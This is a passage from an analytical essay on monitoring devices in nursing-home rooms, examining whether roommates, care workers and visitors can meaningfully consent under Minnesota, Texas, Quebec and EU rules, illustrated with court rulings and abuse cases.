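If Bea refuses, the monitor stays off and the home may not retaliate against her. The home must then make a reasonable attempt to accommodate Anna, which it can do by offering her another shared room that is free. If no room is free, it must look again every two weeks until it can meet the request. Anna may choose a private room, but she has to pay the private rate, and the home doesn't have to provide one if she can't pay it.

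Anna is the one who moves, and this is one of the law's better features. Members of the workgroup widely agreed that nobody should move the roommate or even ask her to move. If Bea could lose her bed by the window for saying no, she would be much less free to say it. Texas gives roommates less protection, because the Texas Administrative Code allows a nursing home to "place a resident in a different room" to accommodate a request for monitoring, without specifying which resident.

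Bea can also withdraw her consent later, using the form. If she does and Anna's daughter does nothing, the home must remove the device. If Bea leaves, the daughter must remove or disable the monitor before a new roommate arrives, unless that person has already agreed in writing. Texas has a similar rule for new roommates. The Texas Administrative Code's *Annual Consent by a Roommate* also requires fresh consent every year in the state supported living centers, which mainly serve people with intellectual disabilities. Asking every year would suit nursing homes too, since a resident who signed two years ago may have forgotten that she can withdraw.

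### Where the procedure breaks down

The offer of another room helps little in a full nursing home. The staff can check every two weeks and find nothing for months, and the statute sets no deadline. When a bed comes free, it is in a room with another person who can also refuse monitoring. By then, Anna may have grown fond of Bea, or she may find a new room bewildering. A private room avoids most of these problems, so residents who can afford one can have monitoring that poorer residents may never get.

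A shortage of beds also puts pressure on Bea, who has to go on living beside Anna after disappointing her. The home can't punish Bea for refusing, but the statute doesn't stop Anna's daughter from asking again at every visit, or from telling Bea that Anna will have to leave because of her.

Conditions tend to fail because someone has to carry them out. An aide must cover the lens before undressing Bea and uncover it afterwards, every day. Levy and colleagues think overburdened staff are unlikely to make this a priority, and they found that state laws were unclear about who was responsible. Minnesota's workgroup saw the same problem but did not solve it. Some members suggested that the resident or her representative should carry out the conditions, perhaps by remote control. But Anna's daughter would have to be watching the room through the camera to know when to turn it off.

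Texas makes the roommate, or her guardian or legal representative, responsible for making sure that the monitoring respects her conditions. That is a lot to expect of someone who may be unable to reach the camera or remember what she signed. Conditions are far more reliable when they don't depend on anyone's memory. Utah, for instance, requires the roommate's consent to state the hours of recording, which a timer can enforce. A ban on recording sound is even simpler to enforce, by using a camera without a microphone.

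Minnesota's wording may even discourage staff from helping. Nobody may knowingly obstruct a monitor without permission from "the resident or resident representative", unless someone has withdrawn consent. If Bea asks Carl to cover the lens for an hour while Dina visits, her request may not protect him, because "the resident" in this rule may mean only Anna. A condition on the signed form ought to settle the matter, but the statute doesn't make that explicit. Bea can avoid the doubt by withdrawing her consent altogether, but that goes much further than she wanted.

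The veto is weakest when relatives represent both women. Suppose Bea can't decide for herself, so her son signs for her. Levy and colleagues point out that the two representatives may then negotiate with each other instead of involving the residents. The son might welcome a camera that he doesn't have to pay for, especially if Anna's daughter promises to send him anything worrying. Two well-meaning relatives who don't live there could then put a camera in a room where neither resident wants one. Minnesota's main protection against this is the rule that Bea's son must ask her first, and how well it works depends on how fairly he asks.

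Bea might also have no representative. Minnesota recognises a court-appointed guardian, a health care agent or someone the resident has designated in writing. If Bea lacks capacity and has none of these, nobody can give valid consent for her and the monitor has to stay off. Anna's daughter may not be able to find this out, since Bea's capacity is a private medical matter. The workgroup considered what the law should do when a family doesn't know whether a roommate has capacity or who represents her, but couldn't agree.

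### Pointing the camera away

Pointing the camera away from Bea protects her only in some room layouts. A camera beside Anna's bed might show just the bed and the wall behind it. But if the two beds face each other, or Bea has to pass Anna's bed to reach the bathroom, the daughter can't keep Bea completely out of view.

Angling the device away doesn't stop its microphone from picking up Bea's conversations, so she would be wise to consent only if the microphone is turned off, a condition both Minnesota and Texas allow. Anna might lose some evidence as a result. But Bea would otherwise give up the privacy of all her conversations in that room for evidence that may never be needed, so it seems reasonable to let her insist.

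A radar device that tracks movement across the whole room might show when Bea gets up at night, how long she spends in the bathroom and when she has company. Turning it towards Anna won't help if its range includes both beds. And if it captures neither sound nor video, it falls outside Minnesota's definition, so the daughter doesn't have to ask Bea. Leaving out a pad under one mattress made sense, but the same wording also leaves out a device that tracks both women. A better definition would depend on whose movements, image or voice the device picks up.

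### Installers who do not ask

Some families want to record in secret, usually because they suspect a member of staff. Asking the roommate makes this harder, since Bea might mention the camera to the aide the daughter suspects. Levy and colleagues describe a survey of 273 staff at nursing and assisted living facilities, in which respondents said one problem with covert cameras is that roommates' consent can't be obtained.

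Minnesota allows a family to use a monitor for up to 14 days without notifying the home. The exception applies if the resident or representative reasonably fears retaliation, if the home has failed to answer a written concern in time, or if someone has already reported the concern to the police or the state's abuse reporting centre. The family still needs Bea's consent to record her during those two weeks, because the exception waives only the duty to give the form to the home. The family must send a completed form to the state's long-term care ombudsman, and a completed form needs the roommate's consent. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Electronic Monitoring Consent*, a summary for the public, also lists a roommate's written consent among the things a resident needs before placing a device.

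The workgroup's members generally agreed that a roommate's privacy should perhaps outweigh the fear of retaliation, and they discussed requiring notice to the home, without exceptions, whenever there was a roommate. The final law doesn't require this, but the family must give the home the form if a new roommate moves in during the 14 days. A family may still struggle to keep the monitor secret from the home when there is a roommate. Bea has to know about it, and if she lacks capacity, her medical professional has to assess her.

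Texas gives the roommate much less protection. Under the Texas Health and Safety Code's *Covert Use of Electronic Monitoring Device*, monitoring is covert if the device is not open and obvious and nobody has told the home or the state department about it. The definition doesn't mention roommates, and Levy and colleagues found no requirement to obtain a roommate's consent. Texas was the only one of the seven states they studied that permitted covert monitoring. The home may not discharge a resident for covert monitoring, and the Texas Health and Safety Code's *Criminal and Civil Liability* gives the installer a defence against state charges of unlawfully intercepting a conversation.

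If the home discovers the device, recording can continue only once the resident has met all the ordinary requirements, including the roommate's consent. The Texas Department of Human Services warns in a form for residents, *Information Regarding Authorized Electronic Monitoring*, that an installer may be civilly liable for unlawfully violating another person's privacy. Bea could perhaps sue Anna's daughter, but only after finding out about the camera. Until then, her only warning would be general information on admission and a sign at the main entrance stating that monitoring "may not be open and obvious in all cases".

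The advantage of Texas's approach is that a frightened or uncooperative roommate can't prevent a family from gathering evidence of abuse. But the family can start recording without any evidence or even suspicion, so Anna's daughter could record Bea for months simply because she preferred not to ask. Minnesota's rule, by contrast, lets Bea block a two-week investigation even if an aide is hurting Anna. A reasonable compromise would let someone independent, such as the ombudsman, approve a short period of secret recording on specific grounds and require the family to tell Bea afterwards.

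Quebec has a narrower exception for long-term care centres. Section 7 of its regulation (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2018) requires the consent of everyone in a shared room unless the purposes of the monitoring "justify proceeding without such consent". That phrase could cover almost anything, but the provincial government interprets it strictly in its guide, *Utilisation par les résidents de mécanismes de surveillance en CHSLD* (2018), where the only example is a roommate who is the target of the monitoring. On that reading, Anna's daughter could proceed without Bea's consent only if she suspected Bea, not if she suspected Carl.

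The exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of the section, which also forbids installing and using a monitor to capture the images or sounds of other residents. A family that suspects a roommate of violence needs to record that roommate. The French text forbids recording "en vue de" (with the aim of) capturing other residents, so incidental recording may be lawful, but the conflict remains when the roommate is the target. The government repeated both the consent rule and its exception in a 2024 pamphlet, *Use of Monitoring Mechanisms by Residents in Residential and Long-Term Care Centres*, and told installers to aim the device in a way that respects other residents' privacy.

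Quebec's human rights commission, the CDPDJ, had suggested clearer wording. In *Commentaires sur le projet de Règlement*, its response to the October 2017 draft, it doubted that anyone could keep a monitor in a shared room from capturing the other residents, whatever the installer intended. It recommended requiring everyone's consent unless there were reasonable grounds to believe that a roommate's behaviour threatened the resident's safety or property. This test is better than one based on the installer's purposes because a relative would need facts about the roommate, not just a sincere worry.

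### When the roommate is the danger

Attilio Cecchetto, a 92-year-old retired tile installer, lived at Sunrise Post Acute, a nursing home in Banning, California. His dementia often made him moan, mumble and yell. In 2025 the home moved Sam Ato Timaloa, 77, into his room. According to NPR's *Violence repeatedly erupts in dementia care despite warnings, inspections show* (2026), Timaloa also had dementia, could not bear noise, especially from roommates, and had served time for attempted murder. State investigators found that the home had moved Timaloa to a different room eight times in four months, the last time into Cecchetto's.

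Overnight, an aide walked in and found blood on the floor, walls and ceiling. A police officer testified that Timaloa said he had punched Cecchetto twice and complained that Cecchetto was too loud. Cecchetto died two days later from blunt force injuries to his face. Timaloa pleaded not guilty to assault, and prosecutors later upgraded the charges to murder. A judge was to rule as early as August 2026 on whether Timaloa was competent to stand trial, but no ruling appears to have been reported by early December. PACS Group, which owns the home, denied negligence.

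California is not among the states known to have an electronic monitoring law, but the case is a useful test of Minnesota's rules. Suppose that Cecchetto's sons had already put a monitor in his room with the consent of an earlier roommate. Unless Timaloa or his representative had agreed in writing, they would have had to remove or disable it before Timaloa moved in, leaving Cecchetto without a monitor just as the danger arrived. A representative might have had reason to refuse, since the footage could be used against Timaloa. It is very hard to defend a veto that lets a person with a record of conflict with roommates, or his representative, prevent the next roommate's family from watching for violence.

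Violence between residents is common enough that the law addresses it. Cornell University research cited by NPR estimated that 5 percent of residents in ten New York nursing homes were physically assaulted by another resident in a month. Not all of those assaults were by roommates. Since the start of 2024, inspectors have faulted nursing homes at least 700 times in federal reports for failing to protect residents from abuse by other residents.

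An exception like Quebec's would help only if the family knew about the danger. Sunrise knew how often it had moved Timaloa, but Cecchetto's sons may not have known, and a home can't freely share one resident's medical history with another's relatives. If the exception depends on what the installer suspects, it may fail when it matters most, and anxious families may use it against roommates who are merely loud or confused. The home, or an ombudsman with access to its records, is better placed to judge whether there are reasonable grounds.

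A plain recorder would have produced evidence of the attack but not stopped it, and even an immediate alert might have come too late to stop two punches. If a home has good reason to think that one resident will hurt another, it should separate them that day, and any grounds for overriding a veto would nearly always justify moving one of them as well. Monitoring without the roommate's consent makes most sense as a stopgap for the hours or days until the home finds another bed, with staff close enough to respond.

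The exception should also require evidence about the particular person. Researchers have found that residents who assault others are more likely than other residents to have dementia, but about half of nursing-home residents have it and most of them are not violent. If a diagnosis or a habit of shouting were enough, Cecchetto himself could have lost his right to refuse a camera.

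## Care workers: whether staying in the job counts as consent

Nobody has asked Carl to sign anything about the monitor on Anna's shelf. Levy and colleagues found no process for obtaining workers' consent in any of the seven state laws they compared. They write that the law treats workers' consent as "implied by continued employment", as it does in other workplaces.

The reasoning is that Carl has accepted the monitor along with the rest of the job, because he knows about it and keeps working and taking his wages when he could ask for other work or resign. People often reason this way about night shifts and uniforms, and it usually seems fair. A cashier who takes a job in a shop with a camera over the till has little reason to complain about the camera a year later.

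But the cashier knew about the camera before she took the job. Suppose Carl had worked at the home for six years when Anna's daughter brought in her monitor. He can refuse this new condition only by giving up a job he already has, and he would lose far more by doing that than the cashier would have lost by passing over a vacancy.

### What Carl knows and what he can refuse

A care worker may not know about the monitor. *Cameras on beds* (Berridge, Halpern and Levy, 2019) reports Berridge's 2016 survey of facility staff, which Levy and colleagues also drew on. Of the 103 facilities that allowed families' cameras or had one in use, fewer than half required any notice, such as a sign. More states have passed laws since then, and some require signs, so workers are probably better informed today. But some families still record covertly, and staff can't accept a monitor they don't know about.

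A worker who has read a sign may still not know what the device does. Emilsson, Karlsson and Svensson (2023), in *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes*, interviewed Swedish staff roughly six months after their employer introduced bedroom cameras. Although the staff operated the cameras themselves, some had at first wrongly believed that the cameras recorded all the time and filmed them at work, and one still didn't know whether the cameras picked up sound. Carl, who sees only a white object on a shelf, is unlikely to guess that it writes a summary of his morning's work.

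He could in principle resign. Levy and colleagues cite 2016 figures showing that nursing assistants earned a median wage of $11.87 an hour and had an average income of about $19,000 a year. Their injury rate was 3.5 times that of the typical American worker. Most were women of colour, and nursing-home workers generally had no union. Pay has risen since then, but these workers still have little to live on between jobs.

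A defender of implied consent could cite another of their figures, estimates of staff turnover ranging from 43 to 86 percent. Turnover that high shows that care workers can quit, but not that they can refuse to be recorded and keep their jobs. Homes that are always short of staff may also be reluctant to lose someone over a camera, which gives Carl somewhat more leverage than his wage suggests. But if he quit, he would probably go to another care home, where another family may have put up a camera.

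Carl can't easily keep his job and refuse to be recorded, because the job requires him to go into the room. Levy and colleagues point out that a social visitor can usually decide whether to enter a monitored room, while staff often can't, because residents need them there. If Carl refuses, another aide must wash Anna, and if nobody is free she goes unwashed. A manager could fairly call that neglect. Carl is also likely to feel that he ought to go in, since an aide who is fond of Anna will do so whatever he thinks of the camera.

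The home could assign Anna to a colleague who doesn't mind being recorded. That works when there is one monitored room and several aides, but not when half the corridor has cameras. In *Granny Cams for More than Watching Granny*, Plante (2025), a representative of the Canadian union CLAC, advises members with a moral objection to wear a face mask or to request a different resident on religious grounds. A mask does not disguise a voice, and the fact that a union representative recommends one shows how little an individual worker can do.

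Carl's decision to stay shows that he prefers the job with the monitor to no job. That is weak evidence that he finds the monitor bearable, but staying isn't informed consent, because nothing he could say would change whether the monitor runs.

It doesn't follow that the monitor wrongs him. A state inspector may watch Carl at work without his agreement, and most people would think that proper because the inspector has a good reason to be there. Anna's daughter needs a good reason too, and Carl's coming to work doesn't give her one. Only Washington, of the seven states, required something like this. A resident there had to identify a threat to her health, safety or property before monitoring began, and she and the home had to review the need for it at least every three months. Most of the other states let a resident monitor her room for any reason or none.

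### The camera at Neilson Place

In 2017, staff unplugged Mary Ann Papp's camera and turned it away from her bed. The state's investigation, described in the Star Tribune's *Minnesota surveillance camera ruling a victory for nursing home residents* (2017), suggests that managers had a large part in this, although aides appeared to be defending their own privacy.

Papp's daughter had installed the camera after a blister the size of a baseball appeared on her mother's heel and the home couldn't clearly explain it. Staff sometimes covered the lens with a towel. Once they took the camera out of the room, and the family reported a theft to the police. Administrators had told staff to ask Papp about switching it off every time they gave her care. If she said no, they were to tell her she would have to move to another room. In early May a supervisor asked her to sign a statement that the home did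 not permit photographic, video or audio monitoring during personal care. Papp, who had said the camera made her feel safe, refused. The health department held the home responsible for emotional abuse.

An aide may reasonably prefer not to be filmed while washing someone. But Neilson Place acted on that preference by repeatedly pressing a disabled woman, who depended on its staff for nearly everything, to give up the camera she wanted in her own private room. It isn't clear whether the aides who reached to unplug it were following instructions or acting for themselves.

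The investigators also found that after the camera arrived, staff went into Papp's room less often and stopped talking with her. They may have been punishing her, being careful, or both, since aides tend not to make a joke if they worry about how it will sound on a recording. Levy and colleagues warn that notice of monitoring can discourage abuse but also harmless behaviour, including sensitive conversations with residents. Either way, Papp lost company. So a family has a practical reason to care what staff think of a camera, even if staff have no right to veto it.

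### Vigi Santé: a family's camera and an employer's

Staff at a Quebec care home objected through their union. The Quebec Court of Appeal's 2017 decision in *Vigi Santé ltée c. Syndicat québécois des employées et employés de service* depended on whether the employer was the one watching them.

In September 2013 a man put a visible camera in his mother's room with the permission of the home's director. It pointed at her bed and the place where she sat, and it sent live pictures and sound to her three children, two of whom lived abroad. They could take still photographs but not record video. The home had no access to the images, and it told staff about the camera soon after it was installed. The son checked the camera several times a day. He said he was very satisfied with the care and had installed the camera to calm his and his siblings' anxiety. The family also employed a companion, who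 sat with his mother from ten until six, six days a week.

The union filed a grievance that October. It relied on section 46 of Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms, which gives employees a right to fair and reasonable working conditions. Quebec's labour arbitrators had long held that continuous surveillance generally breaches this right unless the employer can show reasonable grounds for it.

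The arbitrator agreed with the union in 2014. He reasoned that the device was a surveillance camera, whatever the son intended, because it let someone see, hear, assess and photograph staff every time they cared for the resident. By allowing it, the employer had adopted the family's reasons, which he found amounted to excessive worry about a woman who was well looked after. He ordered the home to remove the camera, and the Superior Court let his decision stand.

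The Court of Appeal overturned it by two votes to one. Justice Étienne Parent, for the majority, thought the arbitrator should have asked whether the employer was watching its employees through the camera. It wasn't, since it had no control over the camera and never saw the pictures. He wrote that the Charter protects employees from unjustified surveillance by their employer but doesn't forbid every device that might capture their image. He compared the staff to convenience-store clerks, who spend whole shifts in front of cameras meant to deter thieves, even though the shop doesn't have to prove that any clerk has misbehaved. He also noted that no individual employee had complained and that the room was the resident's home.

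His most interesting argument was about the companion, who could watch the staff for eight hours a day. If indirect observation by the family made working conditions unreasonable, the home might have to limit her hours or the husband's visits. When asked about this at the hearing, the union's lawyer accepted that it was possible.

Justice Lorne Giroux dissented. The court could set aside the arbitrator's decision only if it was unreasonable, and he thought the decision was one of several defensible answers. The room was a workplace as well as a home, and the camera captured all the care that staff gave there. He dismissed the companion argument as a hypothetical case that the arbitrator had never decided. On 26 April 2018, the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear an appeal, according to the law firm Lavery's *Souriez! Vous êtes filmés* (2018).

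The companion argument shows that a worker is not necessarily wronged when a relative can see him work. It is less convincing as a defence of cameras in general, because Carl can see a companion, chat to her and notice when she goes home, and she can't replay his morning to somebody else. The Quebec camera was also visible and showed only live video, and the family had no quarrel with the staff, whereas Anna's monitor stores clips and generates text about them.

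The majority did not decide whether an employer should let a family install a camera whose purpose is to watch staff. The parties had asked, but Justice Parent declined to answer without facts in front of him. He added that the outcome might have been different if the employer had used the family to watch staff indirectly. The judgment therefore gives limited support to a family that installs a camera because it suspects an aide, which is the most common reason for installing one.

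It is also difficult to separate the family's camera from the employer's. A manager without access to the live pictures may still see the few minutes that matter, because a worried relative will bring them to the office. In an earlier Quebec case, which both the court and Lavery discuss, a daughter hid a camera in the television in her father's room, and the home dismissed an employee after seeing the recording. The arbitrator admitted the recording as evidence, and the Superior Court upheld the arbitrator in 2010. The judge held that the daughter's reasons for filming were irrelevant because the employer had not colluded with her. Deshaies, a Quebec lawyer who summarised *Vigi Santé*, observes that the Court of Appeal did not address what an employer may do with a family's images if they show wrongdoing.

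Employers do use footage from cameras they didn't install. *Iowa assisted living facility reports resident's camera captured staff neglect* (Kauffman, 2026) describes a facility that used a family's camera to document its own staff's neglect of a resident. That seems a good use of the footage. But an employer that couldn't have justified filming its staff all day can get much the same evidence this way without justifying anything. It would make more sense to consider who can open the footage as well as who put up the camera. If the home's managers have a login to Anna's monitor, the home should have to justify the monitor as if it had installed it.

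### Dismissals over footage

Jannet Smykalski had worked at St. Michael's, a long-term care home in Edmonton, Alberta, since 2004. In 2018 the daughter of a resident with dementia noticed bruises on her mother's arms and legs and hid a camera in the room. Canadian HR Reporter's *Alberta care home unjustly dismisses nursing attendant over complaint* describes what happened next.

In one clip, the resident hit another attendant while she and Smykalski were washing her, and the attendant seemed to slap the resident back. Smykalski then turned off the television and the lights, apparently leaving the resident in the dark. In another clip, Smykalski got shampoo in the resident's eye and did not apologise. The home dismissed both attendants that October. Its letter to Smykalski accused her of serious abuse and of failing to report her colleague.

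An arbitration board found no cause for any discipline. The alleged slap took a fraction of a second, while Smykalski was busy cleaning the resident, and the video didn't show a hand making contact. The board believed her when she said she had seen no slap. It also accepted that she had turned off the lights so that a tired woman could rest, and that she had left the door open to a lit hallway, which the video was too poor to show. The shampoo was an accident. The board said the daughter may have found the treatment uncaring, but that this was different from abuse. It ruled in November 2020, two years after the dismissal.

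The other award is less favourable to the worker. Hayes (2014), an Ontario arbitrator, ruled on the dismissal of a personal support worker with 18 years' seniority. Video from a resident's room showed him wiping and blowing his nose on a blanket as he put it on her bed. Hayes called this serious and unacceptable but thought dismissal was too harsh. He ordered the home to reinstate him with a five-day suspension on his record and no back pay for the nine months he had been out of work.

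In both cases the employer reacted more severely to the footage than an independent person did later. Two cases don't establish a pattern, and sound dismissals may never have reached arbitration. But employers plausibly have a reason to overreact, because a family can show a damaging clip to a reporter. These workers had unions and access to arbitration. Most American aides have neither, and their employers can usually dismiss them without proving cause.

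The video partly helped Smykalski because the board could check it for the slap and didn't find one. Some workers want cameras for this reason. Several of the managers and staff in Berridge's survey said that footage could settle accusations, and one administrator wrote that most of the allegations they had investigated were unfounded. But a recording clears people only if they can get all of it. Texas and Illinois, according to Levy and colleagues, admit such recordings in legal proceedings only if they are unedited and show the date and time. Those rules don't bind a manager who is deciding whether to dismiss Carl based on a 40-second clip. The home should let him see the clip and the minutes around it before it decides.

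### What unions ask for, and the families' reply

Plante writes that every few months an upset member calls about a family's camera. Some members associate cameras with dictatorships that used them against citizens, and others have religious objections to images of people. Many are very anxious about being accused of abuse, which can end a career. Plante thinks some employers make such accusations too freely. The union's first step is to tell management that recording causes performance anxiety. Plante thinks the video itself is hard to challenge legally, but unions have won limits on it, and many employers now allow families to record video but not sound.

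The CSQ, a federation of Quebec unions with more than 200,000 members, responded to the province's draft regulation on cameras in *Projet de règlement sur les caméras en CHSLD* (2017). It asked for an official register of devices, because families would not have to tell the home about them. It also wanted tighter rules on keeping recordings, a complete ban on publishing them, and penalties for people who deliberately broke the rules. More broadly, it argued that cameras leave exhausted families with a job that belongs to care homes and the government, and hide the real problem, which is too few staff.

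Neither Plante nor the CSQ asks for cameras to be off during care. At Neilson Place, management made that demand. It is still an obvious clause for a union to seek in a collective agreement, because Carl is in the room mainly to wash, dress and lift people. Covering the lens at those times would remove him from most of the recordings, and it would also keep Anna's daughter from seeing her undressed.

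Families reply that abuse happens during care. The aide who handled Jackie Hourigan roughly was dressing her at the time, and the disputed clips from Edmonton show two attendants washing a resident. Connie Billmeier's brother had dementia and lived in an assisted living facility. A state investigation found that he died after one staff member repeatedly punched him in the face while another held him down. When Minnesota's legislature was considering its camera bill, Billmeier told the Star Tribune that an employee who knows about a camera "is going to make a better choice". A clause that has cameras switched off during care would also let the person the family is worried about control the camera.

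This reply is very strong when the family suspects an aide, but much weaker otherwise. The same article describes Patty Sagert, who put three cameras in her father's room because he had begun to limp and couldn't say why. She found that he was getting out of bed and wandering late at night, and the facility increased its night checks. She would have learned as much if the cameras had been off whenever an aide was helping him. A sensible clause would therefore depend on why the family wants the monitor. If Anna's daughter wants to know about falls, the monitor can be off while Carl washes Anna. If she has found bruises, it should stay on, and she should have to tell someone other than Carl about them.

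### What staff say about cameras

The most widely cited figures on staff attitudes mostly reflect the views of managers. Berridge sent her survey through two trade association newsletters with a combined total of about 22,000 recipients, mostly administrators and executive directors. The 273 respondents came from 39 states and Washington, D.C., and nobody can calculate a response rate. People with strong feelings about cameras were probably more likely to reply.

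Respondents listed more drawbacks (323 comments) than benefits (200). The most common drawback was invasion of residents' privacy, raised by 172 respondents, many of whom extended the concern to roommates, staff and visitors. Another 111 saw cameras as a way to deter abuse or find out whether an accusation was true. Only 32 mentioned harm to staff, such as stress or feeling distrusted, while 52 thought that cameras would improve care by keeping staff "on their toes". These counts don't show that few aides mind, because the respondents were mostly people whom the cameras would help to supervise others. Eleven percent said that their own facility had initiated the use of a camera in a resident's room, and Berridge and colleagues expected homes to do this more often, partly to monitor staff.

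Emilsson and colleagues interviewed twelve night staff, three day staff and a manager at three homes in a small Swedish municipality, where 44 of about 50 residents had cameras. The staff were uncomfortable at first with the thought of being filmed, but later showed considerable enthusiasm for the cameras. When several bed alarms sounded at once, a night worker could see that one resident had only dropped a blanket while another was on her feet, and run to the right room. Staff working alone on different units could check the screen for one another. The staff did not think the cameras could replace visits, because a camera doesn't show that someone has soiled the bed.

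This is good evidence that workers will accept a camera that helps them, but much weaker evidence about Anna's monitor. The Swedish staff held the screen themselves and switched the cameras on for the night, and a log recorded who looked and when. Viewing sessions lasted only a few minutes. Nobody declined to be interviewed, but a manager chose whom to invite, which may have discouraged complaints.

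*The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, a systematic review of research on mental health wards, found something similar. Staff got used to video cameras in communal areas and valued the footage as evidence against allegations. Some reported feeling safer. But a communal area is much less private than a bed where an aide is changing someone. People also get used to many things they would have refused if asked, so getting used to a camera is no better evidence of consent than staying in the job.

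### Home-care workers and nannies

Implied consent is harder to defend in some ways and easier in others when the work is in a private house. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) examines how domestic workers in Britain see their employers' smart home devices. Participants mostly described themselves as bystanders with little or no control over their own privacy. One participant, a live-in nanny from the Philippines, had worked in a house with cameras in her bedroom.

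Almost every part of the argument that staying in the job counts as consent fails for the live-in nanny. If she had resigned, she would have lost her home as well as her wage, and a migrant worker may also need the job to stay in the country. She could not get out of view by going home at the end of a shift. A camera in a nanny's bedroom also does very little to protect a child, so the employer would struggle to justify it even if she had agreed.

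The employer has a stronger case in the rest of the house. It is the family's home, and a parent who leaves a baby with someone new understandably wants to look in. Many participants acknowledged that the cameras had benefits. The changes they wanted were fairly limited, and a parent could accept all of them and still check on the baby. One asked for a break area where devices could not record without workers' consent, and another objected to employers sharing footage with other people. Several thought employers should at least disclose the cameras.

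The distinction that decided *Vigi Santé* helps little here, because when a family employs a nanny or carer directly, the family's camera is the employer's camera. If Carl worked for a home-care agency instead, the client would install the device and the agency would employ him, and each could tell him to take his objection to the other. The study also found that agencies can themselves put workers' privacy at risk. Electronic monitoring laws don't apply there, so Carl wouldn't benefit from their rules on signs either.

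### The law on monitors that employers install

In the United States, a worker's best legal protection against an employer's camera is probably a union. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law in most private workplaces, held in a 1997 case about Colgate-Palmolive that an employer must bargain with its employees' union before installing hidden cameras at work. The employer must negotiate in good faith but doesn't have to reach an agreement, and the duty doesn't cover the many aides without a union. Federal labour law also excludes workers employed directly by a household, so a nanny hired by a family has no right to bargain under it.

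This law is hard to apply to a family's monitor. Where a state gives Anna the right to have one, her nursing home can't bargain away that right. The union could still ask to negotiate over what the home does with any footage it receives, which may matter more to Carl than the camera. Carl would have trouble suing afterwards. Levy and colleagues found that New Mexico gave homes and residents a complete defence if they had followed its monitoring statute. Utah shielded homes from claims by anyone other than the resident or roommate, unless an employee or agent of the home had caused the problem.

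The European Union has gone further on paper. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A care home in the EU therefore may not run software that labels Carl "irritated" from his face or voice while he dresses Anna. The home might argue that spotting an angry aide is a safety measure, but if that were enough, the ban would have no effect in any workplace where people look after others. The ban doesn't cover descriptions of what Carl did, such as pulling Anna's arm, because they aren't inferences about his feelings.

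The Act also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, which includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. As of December 2026, this duty is not yet in force. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026). The regulation postponed the duty for these systems until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

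Even then, the duty may not cover the monitors that care homes are most likely to buy. The manufacturer of a fall detector can say that the device isn't intended to evaluate anyone's work, even though it monitors Carl whenever he is in the room. When the duty does apply, workers must be notified but have no right to refuse.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines that employees can rarely consent freely to an employer's use of their data, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. An employer should normally rely on another legal ground and be able to defend it. This is more honest than implied consent, because the employer must give a reason for recording Carl instead of treating his attendance as permission.

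Most of this would not apply to Anna's daughter, because the AI Act exempts individuals who use a system for purely personal purposes from its duties. The manufacturer still may not sell software designed to read emotions at work, but if the daughter pointed an ordinary monitor at her mother's bed in a European care home, the Act wouldn't require her to tell Carl anything.

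## Visitors: door signs and the law on recording speech

Dina has no job to lose over the monitor, and she is in front of it for perhaps an hour a week. Electronic monitoring laws give her little more than a sign on the door. If the device records sound, she may also be protected in the United States by much older federal and state laws that restrict recording other people's conversations. How much those laws help her depends largely on who agreed to the microphone.

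### What a visitor learns from the signs

Illinois requires two signs, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Notice to visitors* sets their wording. The home must post a notice at every entrance open to visitors saying that some residents' rooms "may be monitored electronically by or on behalf of the residents", and another at the door of each monitored room saying "This room is electronically monitored." The Illinois Department of Public Health's *Authorized Electronic Monitoring in Long-Term Care Facilities Code* requires the entrance sign to be at least the size of a sheet of letter paper. When the law extends to assisted living in January 2027, those establishments will need only the sign at the room door.

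That sign is the more useful of the two because it concerns the room Dina is about to enter. But she can't tell from it whether the device has a microphone, who can listen, or how long anyone keeps the recordings. If she assumes it's a camera used to detect falls that doesn't record sound, she may talk freely. Minnesota's entrance sign at least mentions audio devices.

Texas also uses both places, with a general notice at the home's entrance and a required notice at the door of any resident who monitors openly. A family that monitors covertly puts nothing on the door, so the entrance notice warns that monitoring may not be open and obvious. A visitor in Texas therefore can't assume that a room without a sign is unmonitored. That assumption is safer in Illinois, where the device must be in a conspicuous place.

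Quebec requires a sign that is visible to everyone who enters a long-term care centre but does not let anyone work out where a device is, according to the Cabinet de la ministre responsable des Aînés et de la Lutte contre l'intimidation's *Entrée en vigueur prochaine du Règlement concernant les modalités d'utilisation de mécanismes* (2018). This is probably because Quebec allows hidden devices, and a sign on the room door would reveal them.

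The province's human rights commission, the CDPDJ, had recommended telling visitors about a device in the particular room they were visiting, unless there were reasonable grounds not to, so that they could make an informed decision about their own privacy. The government did not adopt this, yet the minister, Francine Charbonneau, announced that everyone affected by monitoring could now make an informed decision. It is hard to see how a visitor could when she knows only that any room might have a microphone. She must either watch her words throughout the building or ignore the sign.

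### Whether walking past a sign is agreement

Homes and installers may argue that a visitor who reads the sign and goes in has agreed to be recorded. Nobody makes Dina enter, and guests generally accept the rules of the house they visit. This argument has some merit if Bea consented to the monitor, because Bea is Dina's host. If nobody asked Bea, the rule comes from Anna's daughter, who is not Dina's host. The argument is also weaker if Bea can't leave her bed, because Dina must then accept the recording or stop visiting. If Bea can walk to the lounge, Dina loses little by meeting her there.

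The argument is weaker when the visitor is a lawyer. Suppose Anna wants to revoke her daughter's power of attorney and asks a lawyer to visit, and the lawyer sees the sign and goes in. The confidentiality of their conversation belongs to Anna, so the lawyer can't give it up by entering, and the person who controls the microphone is someone who especially shouldn't hear what they say. The lawyer may also put Anna's legal privilege at risk. Privilege generally keeps conversations between lawyer and client out of court only if the client meant them to be confidential, and an opponent could argue that nobody speaks confidentially near a microphone they know about.

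A priest who hears Bea's confession is in much the same position. The CDPDJ notes that the Quebec Charter forbids a priest to reveal what someone told him in confidence, even in court, unless that person or the law allows it. A relative who has the recording has no such professional duty.

Federal law gives long-term care ombudsmen, who take up residents' complaints, a right of private access to residents. Like Carl, an ombudsman has to go into the room to do her job, so her going in is very weak evidence that she accepts being recorded. The complaint may also be about the person who installed the device.

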